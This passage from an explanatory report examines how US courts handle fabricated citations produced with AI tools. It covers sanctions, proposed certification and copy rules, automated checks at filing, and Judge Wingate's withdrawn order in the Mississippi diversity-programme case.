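Most of the known American cases involve people without lawyers, who have no law licence to lose. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York's state judges were not imposing large fines on these litigants. Judges in northern Mississippi have been firmer. In 2025 one ordered a man suing Amazon to pay what the company spent responding to his fabricated citations. According to Ropes & Gray, Judge Michael Mills dismissed another unrepresented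 plaintiff's federal claims partly as a sanction. Such orders may deter people who often return to court, but someone who sues only once is unlikely to have read them.

### Making people certify what they did

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit considered a rule for briefs filed in its own court. Lawyers and people representing themselves would have had to certify either that no generative AI program was used to prepare the document or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy.

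The court received 13 comments from judges, professors and lawyers. Many said that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court dropped the proposal in 2024 and posted a notice reminding lawyers of their duties. UTCLE, the University of Texas's programme of courses for lawyers, reported that the court had decided against a special AI rule "at this time".

The critics were right that the rule would have duplicated existing duties. A lawyer who signs a brief without looking up the cases would probably sign a second certificate too. The rule would also have done nothing about errors that do not come from AI, or that the lawyer says do not. Martin, whom Aycock sanctioned in the *Palmer Home* case, blamed her errors on a private document of her own summaries. And now that the main research services contain AI, almost every brief might need the second certificate, so judges would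 learn very little from it.

But a certificate makes it much harder for a lawyer to plead ignorance later, an advantage the comments seem to have undervalued. If Wilson had signed a statement that a human had checked the AI's text, she could hardly have claimed not to know that it needed checking. A similar rule in Aycock's court would also have given Ridgeway and McClinton a reason to ask their co-counsel about AI, since neither could have honestly certified the briefs otherwise.

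In *LNU v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit ordered one firm, whose lawyers had already misled the court, to provide sworn statements about AI for two years. This compromise spares everyone else the paperwork, but it applies only after a first offence. According to UNC Law Library, a Florida Supreme Court rule requires people to verify that the authorities in their filings exist. A rule of that kind requires a specific check and avoids having to define AI.

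### Training, copies and checks at filing

Courts order training more often than they check whether it works. Training is cheap, and it can help lawyers who do not know that AI invents cases. But Williams had taken courses on AI and still did not check her citations. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief containing quotations that did not exist. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

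When the lawyer learned of the error, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He knew the risks of AI and still did not read the decisions. Training that has lawyers practise checking a brief is more likely to help than training that tells them again that AI makes mistakes.

Requiring copies of cited cases would force someone at least to find them. Shay Elbaum has proposed that everyone, with or without a lawyer, attach a copy of any unpublished case they cite, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). Unpublished cases are the hardest to find on free websites. In Aberdeen, the rule would have covered the three database citations in the City's brief about fees. It would have missed *Miller* and both of Withers's false citations, because those three supposedly came from printed volumes.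 A rule covering every case would have caught all six false citations.

Copies would also save judges time and help opponents who cannot afford a research subscription. Requiring them would burden people representing themselves, who may have no way to obtain an unpublished ruling. A careless or dishonest filer could ask AI to write the copy, as the lawyers in *Mata* did, and even a genuine copy proves only that the case exists.

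Of the options, an automatic check when a document reaches the court would most increase the chance of being caught. The electronic filing system would run the kind of lookup that Free Law Project, where Hicks works, already offers for drafts. This would cover lawyers who forgot to check, lawyers who trusted their software and people without lawyers. In the Aberdeen case, it could have flagged the false citations on the day they arrived.

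Such a system should send a notice rather than reject the document, because a false alarm could otherwise make someone miss a deadline. It would have the same limits as other citation checkers, especially with unpublished rulings and misdescribed cases. But simple lookups work well for the most common type of error, and a judge would have the results before spending an afternoon searching.

Oliver Roberts has separately proposed that courts report every AI-related sanction to the federal judiciary's administrative office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina. This would replace one researcher's searches with an official count, but it would not directly prevent false citations, and the count would still omit errors that nobody caught.

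### What courts have adopted

The measures in the table are a mixture of general rules and instructions from individual judges.

| Court | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | 2024 | Rejected an AI certificate and reminded lawyers of their existing duties |
| Southern District of Mississippi | October 2025 | Had no specific rule on AI use by people filing documents |
| Judge Wingate, Southern District of Mississippi | By October 2025 | Second review of draft rulings, with copies of all cited cases |
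| Judge Aycock, Northern District of Mississippi | December 2025 | Told the parties in *Billups* to report AI misuse |
| Florida Supreme Court | By June 2026 | Filers must verify that their authorities exist |
| Ninth Circuit | June 2026 | Two years of sworn statements about AI from one firm |

The entry for the Southern District is current as of 21 October 2025, and the court may have adopted a rule since. Aycock did not need an AI rule to punish the Aberdeen lawyers. In *Fletcher*, Elrod recalled the Fifth Circuit's view that existing rules were enough to deter misuse of AI, and a page later said the problem was getting worse. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the problem is how courts enforce the rules.

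### When the judge's order contains the fabrications

The strictest checking procedure in the table is the one Judge Henry Wingate of the Southern District of Mississippi adopted for his own staff. On 20 July 2025, he issued a temporary restraining order in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a challenge to House Bill 1193, a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Such an order blocks something for a short time while a judge considers a longer-lasting order.

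The order named 11 plaintiffs who were not parties to the case and two defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them. It attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory". It also relied on sworn declarations from four people who, the Fifth Circuit later wrote, "may not even exist". *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) gives the fullest account of these errors.

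The state's lawyers pointed out the problems on 22 July. The next day the court replaced the order with a corrected version, dated 20 July, and removed the original from the public docket. Wingate refused to restore it and called the errors "clerical". The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a 1974 Fourth Circuit decision that does not exist. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) drew attention to that citation within days, following a report by the news site Mississippi Today.

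Wingate did not explain what had happened until Senator Chuck Grassley asked about it in October. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that an early draft had reached the docket by mistake without the usual reviews. He called this "a lapse in human oversight".

That explains the first order better than the second. The court issued the corrected version after the state had identified serious errors, so everyone involved had good reason to check the rest. Wingate's letter does not mention *Cousins*. His word "clerical" is also similar to the excuses of lawyers in earlier cases, such as Renfer's clerical error and Sethi's "typographical errors". Wingate explained, however, that he meant a failure to confirm information rather than a mistake in legal reasoning.

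On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated Wingate's preliminary injunction, the longer-lasting order that followed the restraining order, and told the district's chief judge to reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job" and wrote of "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications" (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

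The fabrications were one reason for the ruling. Smith also thought that Wingate had misread Supreme Court decisions. Most of the errors that Robinson lists were in the July order, not the injunction. But at the hearing, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, one judge asked how the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not influenced the decision to block the law. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Its third member, Judge Catharina Haynes, joined only the opinion's final paragraph, which contains the result.

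The people who sued have lost their protection from the law for now and will have to argue the case again before a new judge. Like Withers and the City, they face delay because of someone else's unchecked draft. They can ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the matter.

### Who checks a judge

Rule 11 does not apply to a judge's own orders. The Enterprise-Tocsin, a Mississippi newspaper, noted that courts discipline lawyers for such errors but judges generally face no equivalent oversight. The Fifth Circuit imposed no sanction on Wingate. Judges also cannot be sued for damages over their rulings, and only Congress can remove a federal judge from office.

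Judges are subject to some checks. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint with the federal court of appeals for the region. A party can ask the judge to correct an order, as the state did in Wingate's case, and can appeal if that fails. In extreme circumstances, the case can be reassigned to another judge. The press and Congress can demand an explanation, and Wingate gave one only after Congress demanded it. In July 2025, the judiciary's administrative office sent courts interim guidance advising them to verify anything AI produced.

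Nearly all of these measures depend on someone noticing the error and being able to prove it. ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reported that Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a ruling that contained fake quotations and misstated the results of cases on the day Wingate replaced his order. In Mississippi, the appeals judges could read the original order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion. Smith wrote that they were "lucky" to have it. A court that replaces a flawed order should therefore leave the original on the docket, clearly marked as withdrawn. The label would address Wingate's stated fear that people would cite the original.

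An internal check can catch false citations before they harm anyone. Under Wingate's new procedure, a second law clerk independently reviews every draft ruling before he sees it, and the staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. If they had done this in July 2025, they would have found that *Cousins* was not on Westlaw.
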